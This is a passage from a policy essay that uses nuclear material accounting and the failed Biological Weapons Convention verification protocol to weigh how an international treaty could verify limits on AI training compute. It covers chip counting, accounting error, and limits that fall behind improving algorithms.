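The operator of a reprocessing plant regularly compares the plutonium that went in with what came out and what remains. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

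MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If every measurement were perfect, material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero unless plutonium had leaked or someone had taken it. In practice, instruments make errors, and some plutonium sticks to pipes or ends up in waste.

Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. Suppose the uncertainty in the yearly balance is 1% of that, the standard the IAEA uses for this type of plant. One standard deviation, σ, is then 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. To have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing, the loss must be at least

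L = 3.3 × σ.

That is 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. If someone took only one, the balance would trigger an alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if nobody had taken anything.

Calculating the material balance every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. The plant handles about 670 kilograms in a month, so σ falls to 6.7 kilograms and the detectable loss to 22. But a patient thief could take a little each month. If the monthly errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and σ for the whole year would be only 23 kilograms. However, a badly calibrated instrument repeats the same error every month, and those errors add up.

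In 2003, Japan disclosed that after 25 years of operation, the accounts of its older reprocessing plant at Tokai were short by 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 3% of what the plant had handled. Officials attributed most of the gap to waste and radioactive decay, but about 59 kilograms, or seven significant quantities, remained unexplained. No evidence of theft emerged, but the accounts could not rule it out.

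Besides checking the accounts, the IAEA uses cameras, seals, design checks and instruments that follow the liquid from tank to tank, and a thief would have to get past these too. More inspectors could take more samples, but they couldn't remove an error built into the instruments.

Inspectors can count chips exactly, which avoids this problem, but it returns if the regime tries to account for computation. If an operator logs everything that 100,000 H100s do in a year, and inspectors can verify the total to within 1%, the unverified 1% equals the output of 1,000 H100s running all year. At the speed MIRI assumes, that is about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is 30 times MIRI's limit for a single training run and three times the threshold for the EU's heavier duties. Limits on the number of chips and how they are connected are much easier to verify than a limit on total computation.

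### Scope

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. Its members began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. In March 2001 the chair of the talks, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text of about 210 pages. It would have worked in three main ways:

- Governments would declare their most relevant facilities, such as biodefense laboratories and vaccine plants.
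- A new international organization would make short visits to some of them, chosen at random.
- Any member could ask for an investigation if it suspected a violation.

In July 2001, the US negotiator Donald Mahley told the other delegations that his government could not support the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, even with changes. The talks stopped within weeks. That December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The convention still has no inspectorate.

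The United States objected mainly that the visits wouldn't reveal much. The same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, a weapons program can fit in a small laboratory, and a cheating state can clean up before inspectors arrive. A visit that found nothing might then give false reassurance. Defenders of the protocol replied that inspectors would compare declarations with what they saw over several years, so no single visit had to prove anything. They added that a state that wanted to cheat would have to do it at an undeclared site, at greater cost and risk.

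The second objection was that inspections could expose secrets. Drug companies feared losing valuable strains and production methods, and officials feared revealing weaknesses in US biodefense. Defenders replied that managed access would let the host cover equipment, close off rooms and refuse samples. They also noted that chemical companies had raised similar fears and then accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

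The United States also argued that the burden was out of proportion to the benefit and would fall most heavily on it because of its large biotechnology industry. The inspection workload would have been small. The text capped visits at about 120 a year worldwide, which about 38 inspectors could have handled at the OPCW's averages of 11 inspector-days per inspection and 35 inspector-days per inspector each year.

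The first two objections were hard to satisfy together, because inspectors would have learned more from longer visits with more sampling, but such visits would also have put more secrets at risk. Every concession that protected companies made the visits less informative, and some defenders complained that US negotiators had asked for such concessions and then called the result too weak. The United States was probably right that a short visit would rarely expose a weapons program. It is less clear that having no visits was better, and nobody has been able to test that.

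An AI inspectorate would face the same conflict if it had to read code and training records to judge what a model can do, but it would mostly avoid the conflict if it only counted chips.

Chips are also easier to monitor than pathogens. A pathogen can multiply from a tiny sample, but chips have to be manufactured, and nearly all advanced ones come from a few factories. Large training runs also need far bigger buildings than a weapons laboratory does. But a compute regime would depend even more on US support than the protocol did. Other countries could have gone ahead in 2001 and inspected each other's laboratories, whereas a compute regime without the United States would leave out most of the world's AI chips.

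### Rules that can't keep up with AI

Inspectors could have money, access and exact counts and still be enforcing the wrong rule. If a treaty fixes a training limit and algorithms become g times as efficient each year, then after t years a run at the limit achieves what once took

g<sup>t</sup>

times as much computation. With g at 3, the factor is 3 after one year and 243 after five, the usual interval between review conferences for the nuclear and biological treaties. Inspectors would report full compliance throughout.

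Arms control treaties rarely change as quickly as AI algorithms can improve. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, but its members first added chemicals to its lists in 2019, after an attack with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The change took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposals, which was fast for a treaty with 193 members. Over the same 20 months, algorithms whose efficiency triples each year would become about six times as efficient.

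Companies can also design products to stay under a fixed limit. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800, whose slower links put it outside the rule, and it later sold a similar version of the H100 called the H800. The government extended the rule to cover these chips in October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek legally trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, so no inspection would have found a violation.

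A treaty could let a technical body revise its limits every year, or it could lower them automatically. If MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP fell to a third of its value each year to match better algorithms, it would be about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> after three years. Governments might hesitate to accept obligations they can't predict, and companies would need time to adjust.

Updating the rules would also create work. The largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks in proportion to the training limit, so the hardware threshold, like the training limit, would have to fall to a third of its previous level each year. On the Pareto curve used for the site counts, each such cut would multiply the number of covered sites by about 2.4, even if nobody bought another chip.
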